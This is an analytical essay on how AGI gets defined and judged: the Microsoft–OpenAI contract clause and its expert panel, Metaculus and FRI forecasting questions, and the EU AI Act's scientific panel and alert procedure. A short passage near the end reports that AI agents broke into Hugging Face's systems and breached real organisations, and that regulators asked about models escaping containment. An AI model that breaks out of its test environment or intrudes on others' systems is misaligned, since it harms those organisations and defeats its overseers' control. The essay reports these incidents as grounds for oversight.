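The figure probably came from what Microsoft expected to earn. California Insider reported from the Musk trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. That target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. It is close enough to the AGI threshold to suggest that the test was meant to let investors collect their return before Microsoft lost its rights, though this is an inference. If the threshold followed the target, it would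 also have kept rising. Four rises of 20% would take $92 billion to about $191 billion, before inflation.

### What depended on the panel

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit foundation. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion. The Decoder reports that the AGI clause had been a major sticking point in the negotiations. OpenAI (2025) announced a compromise under which it could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

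The panel's verdict mattered much less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 either way. The table shows the terms the companies announced.

| Term | If the panel verified AGI | If it never did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Would end at once | Would end in 2030 |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Would continue through 2032, including models built after AGI | Would continue through 2032 |
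| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including over access to the models through its Azure cloud | Would end | No separate end date announced |
| The revenue share | Would end | No end date announced |

The research rights covered the secret methods OpenAI used to develop its models, and any models it built only for research or internal use. They did not cover the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or architecture of its other models, so Microsoft would have kept its rights to those after a finding of AGI.

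The announcement used three different conditions. The revenue share would last until the panel *verified* AGI, and the exclusive rights simply until AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI, the computing power it could use would be limited until AGI was *declared*. Taken literally, these terms meant that a declaration by OpenAI that the panel rejected would have lifted Microsoft's computing limit but left the revenue share in place. The contract may have been more precise than the announcement, but lawyers could have argued over the difference for a long time.

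### What each company stood to gain

OpenAI had good reasons to want the panel to confirm early that it had achieved AGI. Confirmation would have let OpenAI stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, keep its research methods to itself and offer its models through other cloud companies. Microsoft's share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so a year's delay would have cost OpenAI $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue subject to sharing.

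Microsoft would have lost that money and its exclusive rights, so it had a reason to want a late verdict or none. But it also stood to gain from a declaration of AGI. It owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, and a confirmed AGI would probably have made those shares more valuable. Microsoft had also won the right to pursue AGI itself, which The Decoder reports it had been barred from doing until 2030, and a declaration would have removed the limit on its computing power. On balance Microsoft still gained from delay, but it had much less to fear from the verdict than under the old clause.

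### How the panel was meant to work

Under the announced terms, only OpenAI, not Microsoft or the panel itself, could start a review of whether a model was AGI. That was reasonable in this contract, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and the main danger was a premature claim. But if a safety regulator imposed heavy duties after a finding of AGI, a company would prefer to say nothing, and a panel that had to wait for the company's declaration might never get a case.

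In their announcements of October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI did not name the panel's members or say how many there would be, and they gave no standard of proof, deadline or means of appeal. The Decoder reported that the two companies would appoint the panel, while TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* listed who would choose it as an open question. If each company chose half the members, their opposing interests might have balanced out, as they often do in commercial arbitration. That balance would have been harder to achieve if one company chose them all.

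The standard of proof could have decided the result. If the members were 70% confident that a model met the definition, they would have to verify the claim under a "more likely than not" standard, but reject it if they had to be nearly certain.

The panel apparently had a definition to work from. In February 2026, on the day OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that their partnership had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). According to the statement, the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were the same as before. The companies did not reveal the definition, which may have been the charter's, with or without the profit test.

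Neither chief executive seemed to think much of the concept of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Earlier that year Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had also written in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, but seven months later it agreed to a contract that required a yes-or-no answer on whether AGI had been reached.

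### Comparing the profit test with the panel

The profit test is attractive because accountants can measure profit and auditors can check it. The reported wording was less objective, since it depended on whether OpenAI's systems were *able* to generate the money. Someone would have had to forecast future sales and costs, and OpenAI and Microsoft could each have hired an economist to produce the forecast they wanted.

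A more serious problem is that profit is poor evidence of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow system that only places advertisements, while a laboratory that built an AGI and gave it away would make nothing. If two laboratories released equally capable models and then cut their prices to compete, both could fail the test regardless of what the models could do. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* calls the test "patently ludicrous", which is true of it as a definition of AGI, though it makes sense as a way to protect an investor's return.

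A panel could have examined the system itself, for example by testing how well it handled unfamiliar work. But without a published test, outsiders could not have predicted or checked the verdict, and another equally good panel might have disagreed. Published opinions on Astra have already differed that much.

The companies could have combined the strengths of both methods by agreeing on a set of tasks and a pass mark in advance, then having the panel rule on whether OpenAI had reached that mark. Marcus and Brundage did this for a charity bet. Microsoft and OpenAI's contract may have included something similar, but if so, they kept it secret.

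### Why the clause went

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The companies did not publish the cap, but Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that it is $38 billion. OpenAI's announcement did not mention AGI or the panel.

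Most observers concluded that the clause was gone. Field treated its end as a fact in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, while Willison inferred it from the phrase about technology progress and added "as far as I can tell". That conclusion is sound for the payments and the exclusive rights, which no longer depend on a panel's verdict. It is less certain for the research rights, which the companies did not mention in April and which could still end early if a panel verified AGI before 2030.

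The companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership and make it more predictable. This is believable, but it does not explain why they acted only two months after confirming that the AGI process was unchanged.

A commercial bargain explains the timing better. OpenAI had just made a deal with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing, and Microsoft's exclusive rights limited what OpenAI could sell there. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells. Once the exclusive rights ended and the remaining payments had a fixed end date, a panel had very little left to decide. On this reading, the companies could drop the AGI clause without having lost faith in the experts, because they had settled the financial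 terms directly.

The companies may also have decided that they could never agree on what AGI was. Altman's and Nadella's remarks fit that explanation, but both men made them before the October deal, which the companies signed anyway. Or AGI may have begun to look close enough that a dispute was likely. Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but by then the payments no longer depended on the answer. Neither company has said that AGI seeming close was a reason, and the timing alone is weak evidence.

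### What a regulator can learn from the contract

The case shows that a definition can work well as a statement of purpose but be unsuitable as a legal test. With billions of dollars at stake, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the test or the judge twice before removing both from the payment terms. Microsoft also came to reject self-certification by OpenAI, and a regulator has at least as much reason to reject it.

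The contract provides no evidence on whether experts can agree about AGI. Neither company has announced that OpenAI made a formal declaration or that the panel ruled on one, so nobody knows whether the members would have agreed or resisted pressure from the companies. A single ruling with published reasons would have been more useful to a regulator than the companies' announcements.

The panel also had no power to protect the public. Under the announced terms, it could not delay a release or require a safety test, and a finding of AGI would only have changed who owed money and who could use which technology. TechRadar nevertheless suggested that consumers should find an outside check reassuring. Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI came with "appropriate safety guardrails", but the companies did not explain what these were or who would enforce them.

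Two companies can keep their definition secret because they are the main ones harmed if it is bad. A regulator's decision binds companies that never agreed to the test and affects people who had no part in writing it, so the regulator's definition and reasons have to be public and open to challenge. Microsoft and OpenAI could also replace an awkward verdict with a date and a cap on payments. Those terms work for dividing revenue, but a safety law cannot rely on a date because a dangerous system might arrive sooner.

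## Forecasting questions that had to define AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI could keep their definition of AGI secret, but forecasting websites have to publish theirs, because nobody can sensibly predict when something will happen without knowing what would count. Their AGI questions are therefore operational definitions. The oldest one discussed here dates from January 2020, long enough ago to show how well a written test of AGI lasts.

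### The "weakly general AI" question

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, members of the public predict dates and probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Anthony (2020) posed the first of the site's two main AGI questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The original version was Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the wording "weakly general" was added later. To qualify, a system has to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. Metaculus resolves only the question as a whole, so any verdict on a single test is an inference.

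The first test is a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which a chatbot contest offered for a program that could convince the judges in writing that it was human. The contest never awarded that prize and last ran in 2019, so no program can win it now. Chatbots have since fooled people in short written conversations, but forecasters can disagree about whether those experiments were hard enough to count.

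The second is a score of 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that readers need some knowledge of the world to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy. Current models can almost certainly reach that score, and the test is too easy to distinguish between them.

For the third, the system has to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800. Astra's FrontierMath result suggests it would have no trouble with school mathematics. But the rules also require that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't check this because the leading developers don't publish what they train on.

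The last test is an old Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The system has to learn it from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can learn unfamiliar games, but they are only weak evidence that it would pass this test, because those games are turn-based and Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps.

A single system has to pass all four tests. It must also be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress during the game. This rule stops a developer from bundling four specialised programs and calling the package AGI. Counting tests passed by different AIs would therefore overstate progress, since a program built for Atari games can't sit a maths exam. The rule is harder to apply to today's models, which often write software to help with a task. If a model wrote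 a program to play the game and then reported on the program's progress, forecasters could disagree about whether that was one system or two.

### The "first general AI" question

Metaculus's second question sets harder tests and requires only that some people be able to pass them. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, preserves an earlier version of the text.

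One test is a two-hour conversation in which the judges can send text, images and audio and do their best to expose the machine. The system has to pass "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. Another is to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The evidence that current systems could pass is weakest for these two tests. Passing a short written Turing test is little evidence that a system would pass a two-hour one with audio, and a language model can't assemble a car kit without a capable robot.

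The other two tests are benchmarks that are several years old. One is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. The system has to average 90%, which leading models have been doing since 2024. The other is APPS, a set of programming problems. The system has to solve 90% of the interview-level ones with its first answer. Current models could probably do that, but developers have mostly moved on to harder coding tests, so they may never report an APPS score.

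The question's wording changed while people were forecasting. The earlier text required at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as a 90% average, but a February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has only the average. A system could now score zero in five of the 57 subjects and still reach the 90% average if it were nearly perfect in the rest. The link for the model Ferrari now leads to an archived page, which suggests the original has disappeared.

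### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

The latest Metaculus medians are September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the first general system. The table compares them with the medians shown on Anthony's question page in October 2025 and on Metaculus in June 2026.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | About 5 years 8 months |
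| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | About 4 years 8 months |
| Latest | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | About 3 years 2 months |

Each row gives two forecasts from the same site on the same day. The questions have about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, many of whom presumably answered both, so the gap between the two dates should come almost entirely from the definitions. That gap is now a little over three years, down from nearly six a year ago, which means forecasters now expect AI to pass the harder tests much sooner after the easier ones.

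A fixed definition still leaves a lot of uncertainty. The middle half of the latest forecast for the first general system runs from March 2028 to October 2036, more than eight years. That range is far wider than the gap between the forecasts for the two questions, even though everyone is predicting when a system will pass the same four tests.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the field as a whole in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They attribute some of the disagreement about timelines to definitions, but say that people within a single organisation who have the same data often still disagree. Definitions can matter far more than they do on Metaculus, though. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while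 the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, even though jobs consist of tasks.

### A panel that will vote on whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting, relies on a vote instead of a list of tests. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate prediction records. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would likely happen if it does. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part.

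The voters will have to use a set definition of AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The definition uses human performance in 2025 as the baseline, so the standard won't rise if AI makes professionals better at their jobs.

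This is much broader than either Metaculus list, although it doesn't require a robot. A system that fell short in a single occupation wouldn't count as AGI. The definition would also suit a safety law poorly, because it excludes any system that a laboratory keeps for its own use. The internal model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof couldn't have counted, however good it was. The cost limit would also exclude a system that could do everything at six times the cost of a person, even if the price was about to fall.

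The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread because it applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century. If we take the medians at face value, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065.

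At about the time of the survey, Metaculus's median date for the first general system was early 2033, 17 years before the LEAP experts' date. The different definitions must explain part of the gap, but the forecasters also differ, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to forecast it on a website. LEAP's experts may also have been too cautious. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

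### Fixed lists and votes

With a fixed list, a developer can read the tests before building anything and know roughly whether its system would qualify. But the tests can become outdated. The Loebner contest had already been held for the last time when Metaculus began to rely on it, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The question's author can replace an outdated test, but people who have already made forecasts are then predicting something else. If a legal test changed this way, a company that had planned around the old one would have a stronger complaint than those forecasters.

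A panel can take account of evidence that nobody foresaw, such as a model that passes every exam but can't keep a simple project on track. It can also discount a score that came from training on the test questions. But a company can't know in 2026 how the panel will vote in 2035, or who will be on it. Committees of economists date recessions in a similar way, but they do so after the fact, and no company needs their decision before releasing a product.

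The result also depends on who votes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert eight hours, which is far easier to measure than AGI. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If the groups were as far apart on AGI, the panel could reach a majority years earlier or later depending on whether the public's votes counted. LEAP's first surveys included about 1,400 members of the public, easily enough to outvote the 60 superforecasters.

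In an earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) relied on a single judge, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Using one judge rules out a tie, but the outcome depends on that person's opinion.

The two designs overlap because LEAP's voters have a written definition and Metaculus can settle some cases by vote. If people dispute whether a system is weakly general, the Metaculus question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority. In the question about the first general system, the same kind of committee can rule even without a dispute. Either question can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" by the developers, which is close to the self-certification that Microsoft came to reject.

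Metaculus also backdates the result to the day someone first publicly described the successful system. That is fair to forecasters, who were predicting when such a system would appear. A law that backdated legal duties in the same way could put a company in breach before anyone knew those duties had begun.

### Disputes over the wording

Both Metaculus questions are still open, so neither committee's judgement has really been tested. The disputes so far have been about what the questions mean, and the best-documented one is about LEAP. In 2025 FRI asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose the "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that FRI then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. It also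 objects that even the "slow" scenario assumed very fast progress.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the first mistake matters. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and would wrongly report it 20% of the time if progress was slower. Her probability that the panel will report rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, even though she still believes there is only a 23% chance of it. The share of panelists who will choose "rapid" is a third quantity, and that was the one FRI had asked for. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question.

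FRI corrected the report but defended asking about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas researchers can count the panel's votes and score each forecast against the result. That is a good reason to ask about a vote, but forecasters are still predicting how the panel will vote. titotal suggests asking people separately what they believe and what they expect the panel to say.

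The 2026 question about AGI has the same complication, since the 80% is the chance that a majority will say AGI exists. FRI's heading is still "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100". A footnote in the same article also describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Specialists in writing forecasting questions published two definitions in one article, so a board would need to check its own documents carefully for similar inconsistencies.

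Traders on Manifold have argued about both kinds of question. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required industry experts to agree that it had happened, and one trader refused to bet because such experts are "biased". Another bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system rule, both of which come from the Metaculus list. In a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance at 76% that the system that resolves the harder Metaculus question won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Traders could agree that a system had passed that question's four tests and still think they were the wrong tests.

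Metaculus has resolved one AGI question, on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI, and the answer was no. The question was easier to settle because it depended only on what OpenAI said, so nobody had to decide what GPT-5 could do. The same question about Astra would have been harder, because someone would have had to decide whether Brockman's personal view counted as a claim by OpenAI.

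## The EU's scientific panel and its power to raise an alert

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 independent experts to a standing scientific panel under Article 68 of the EU's 2024 AI Act. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can also send the office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a particular model. The Commission may then place heavier duties on the developer, but neither it nor the panel has to decide whether the model is AGI.

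### Who sits on the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for membership. The European Commission chooses up to 60 members from people who answer a public call. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which belong to the EU's single market. Each of these countries gets between one and three members, if someone qualified applies and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

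The European Commission's published list includes 49 members who are nationals of those countries, one more than the minimum, with at least one from each of the 27 EU states. Among them are Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's panel, and Brundage, who made the bet with Marcus. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair, but the Commission makes the final appointment.

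During their term, members can't work for a company that provides AI systems or models. They also can't have a contract with one if it could affect their independence, a condition that leaves some room for judgement. Past employment doesn't disqualify anyone, so Brundage could join after leaving OpenAI. Members have to declare anything that might reasonably look like a conflict of interest, including relevant facts about close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

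The panel is more independent of the companies than of the Commission. The Commission selects the members, decides whether to renew them and appoints the chair. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the secretariat. The Joint Research Centre has also worked on a method for scoring models. Members promise not to take instructions from anyone, but a member who hopes for a second term has some reason to avoid displeasing the Commission.

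### From suspicion to legal duties

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can raise an alert only if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that the model belongs in the Act's class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. An AGI trigger could miss a model that has one dangerous ability and is mediocre at everything else, but the first ground covers it.

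Members of the EU panel can start work on an alert at any time, whereas the panel in the Microsoft contract would have had to wait for the developer to make a declaration.

Getting evidence is harder, because neither the panel nor its members can demand a developer's confidential documents. The Commission first has to appoint a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, and it may add two contributors. If at least a third of the panel agrees (20 of 60 members), the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request the documents. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without them and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, and must give reasons if it refuses.

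The panel can issue an alert only if more than half of all its members support it, which means 31 votes when every seat is filled. Only the rapporteur and contributors may read documents obtained through a request, so if an alert relied on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members would be voting on evidence they hadn't seen. The regulation also allows the panel to adopt a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. That would help a busy panel reach a majority, but the majority would be weaker evidence that the experts agreed.

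The alert must name a contact at the developer and explain the facts and reasons behind it. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can then seek more information from the developer, evaluate the model, request changes or close the alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out an evaluation. Article 93 allows it to go as far as restricting a model's sale in the EU or ordering its withdrawal.

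If the alert concerns the model's legal class, the next step is designation under Articles 51 and 52. A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when developers used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The Commission can also put a model in the class by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For that decision, Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

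- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses there have access
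- the number of registered end users.

The criterion on benchmarks covers how many tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how far it can act on its own and which tools it can use. These are largely the qualities on which rival definitions of AGI differ. Annex XIII doesn't resolve those differences. It gives the criteria no weights and sets no capability threshold, so two careful officials could reach different verdicts on the same model.

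Developers can contest the result in several ways. A company whose model meets the high-impact condition must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, as long as it has new and detailed reasons. It can also go to the EU courts. In technical cases, judges there usually check whether the Commission followed the procedure and whether it made an obvious error, and they would be unlikely to assess the model themselves.

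Under Article 55, the developer of a model in this class must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A developer that meets these duties can keep selling the model after designation, which doesn't impose a ban or a licence requirement.

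### A threshold that moves with the field

The AI Act doesn't use the term AGI. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which ordinary chatbots have done for years. The heavier duties depend on whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so regulators compare a model with other models instead of with people.

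This avoids much of the trouble with defining AGI. The Commission doesn't need to decide which humans to use as the standard, pay them to sit the tests, or settle how a machine's uneven abilities add up to human level. The threshold also rises as models improve. If the EU had set a fixed threshold at GPT-4's level in 2023, it would now apply to many cheap and unremarkable models.

But a model's danger doesn't depend on how it ranks. As scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose, a model that scored 20% would have gone from far ahead of every rival to well behind the best in 16 months, without becoming any less capable of harm. If the ten best models could all help an amateur make a biological weapon, the tenth might be just as useful as the first, yet on a literal reading of the definition it wouldn't match the most advanced models.

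The Act partly protects against this. The compute threshold for the presumption stays the same unless the Commission changes it, so a model above it doesn't lose the presumption just because a better one appears. The panel can also raise an alert about a concrete risk, whatever the model's rank. The protection is weakest for a model trained with little compute that falls behind the leaders but remains dangerous, because someone has to notice the danger first.

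A relative threshold is also harder for companies to plan around, since a rival's release can raise it overnight. The word "recorded" adds to the uncertainty because it could cover only published benchmark scores, or also a laboratory's measurements of unreleased models.

A fixed human-level threshold would change the rules once a model reached that level, which the EU's threshold cannot do. Under the current text, a model that equalled people at every mental task would be in the same class as models that fall well short of that. Legislators who wanted a licence, a pause or an emergency session at that point would have to add a separate trigger. Walter Quattrociocchi, a panel member who teaches computer science in Rome, might not miss such a trigger. He told Key4biz, in *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*, that it matters less whether a technology is "intelligent" than when people can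 safely rely on it for a given task.

### Why the panel advises and the Commission decides

EU law limits how much power an institution can hand to an outside body. The leading case is Meroni, from 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a system of levies on scrap metal, and Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it could supervise, but not wide discretion over policy, because that would transfer choices away from those the treaties had made responsible for them.

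The court later accepted that expert bodies can take some binding decisions. In 2014 it rejected a British challenge to the power of ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, to restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The court found ESMA's discretion narrow enough because ESMA had to apply detailed criteria set out in legislation and the courts could review its decisions.

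These cases suggest that if legislation set the tests and the pass mark for AGI, an EU board that only determined whether a model had passed might be able to issue a binding verdict. A board that wrote its own definition of AGI and then applied it would have the kind of wide discretion that the court objected to in Meroni. This is an inference, since no court has ruled on an AGI board, but it fits the design of the AI Act, in which the Commission weighs seven unranked criteria and the experts advise.

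The Commission can also change the thresholds in Article 51, add benchmarks and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, a type of secondary law that alters non-essential parts of a statute without the full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, each have three months to block a delegated act and can extend that by another three. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

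This division of labour answers part of the democratic objection to an expert board. Specialists can recommend a new test soon after the old one saturates, and politicians answerable to voters can still stop it. But it also reduces some of the speed that makes a board attractive, because a revised threshold normally couldn't take effect until those three months had passed, even if nobody objected.

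### Criticism of the panel's design

The national quotas were controversial before the Commission had chosen any panel members. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, blamed them on the member states, whose approval the Commission needed for the regulation. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, doubted that every small country had someone ready to assess the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to look for people who had tested such models from outside AI companies, and for younger researchers with time to do the work.

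The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) defended the quotas. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, thought that a member from each country would give fair representation and still leave plenty of seats for other specialists. The final list partly satisfies both sides, since it includes people from every EU country as well as researchers such as Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests leading models for deceptive behaviour.

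Choosing outside testers makes the conflict-of-interest rules harder to apply, because testers often need a company's cooperation, and sometimes its money, to examine a model. Zenner argued that some such ties are acceptable if enough other members have none and the group as a whole is impartial. That is reasonable for an advisory body but would be harder to defend for a board whose verdict was final. If even one member had a research grant from a rival of the company that lost, that company could have grounds for a legal challenge.

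The draft regulation required a qualified majority for an alert. The Future of Life Institute objected that this was too demanding for a warning that has no automatic effect, and the Commission lowered the threshold to a simple majority in the final text. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported that the Commission also significantly changed the rules on conflicts of interest and transparency.

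The institute had less success with its request that the Commission publish alerts with the names of the model and company removed. The final regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to confidentiality, but doesn't list alerts. It also doesn't require the AI Office to publish its decision on an alert or to give the panel reasons for closing one. If 31 experts warned about a model and the Office did nothing, the public might never find out. Keeping an unproven accusation private could protect a company that has done nothing wrong, but that argument is much weaker once the Office has closed the alert.

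Pay is another weakness. The regulation provides for paying rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members appear to go unpaid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Those alerts are the most likely to contain something the Office didn't already suspect. Preparing a careful case against a leading model could take weeks, and most members have university jobs.

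The panel also has no laboratory of its own. In November 2026, Finland and Estonia wrote to other EU countries asking for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, as Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports, citing Politico. Hungary had earlier called for a team of independent evaluators with security clearance.

### What the panel has done so far

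Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its full powers to enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. But applications for the panel were open until mid-September, and the Commission didn't appoint the members until the following June, so there was no panel to send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

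Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

During tests in the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had breached real organisations. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds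 second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

The Act's scope may limit the investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the Commission or a court read that exception broadly, a developer could also use it to contest an alert about an unreleased model, even though laboratories often use their most capable systems internally for months before releasing them.

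The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November and was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account, published two days later, doesn't mention an alert, a formal opinion or a designation based on the panel's advice. The panel may still have sent an alert, because the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish them. The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic under its own powers, so the summer's incidents didn't show whether it would act on an unexpected warning.

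## A benchmark formula written for the EU

The AI Act doesn't explain how to measure the "high-impact capabilities" that subject a model to its heavier duties. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a formula that combines a model's results on four benchmarks into one score. Under this proposal, a model would count as having high-impact capabilities if it scored at least as well as a chosen reference model.

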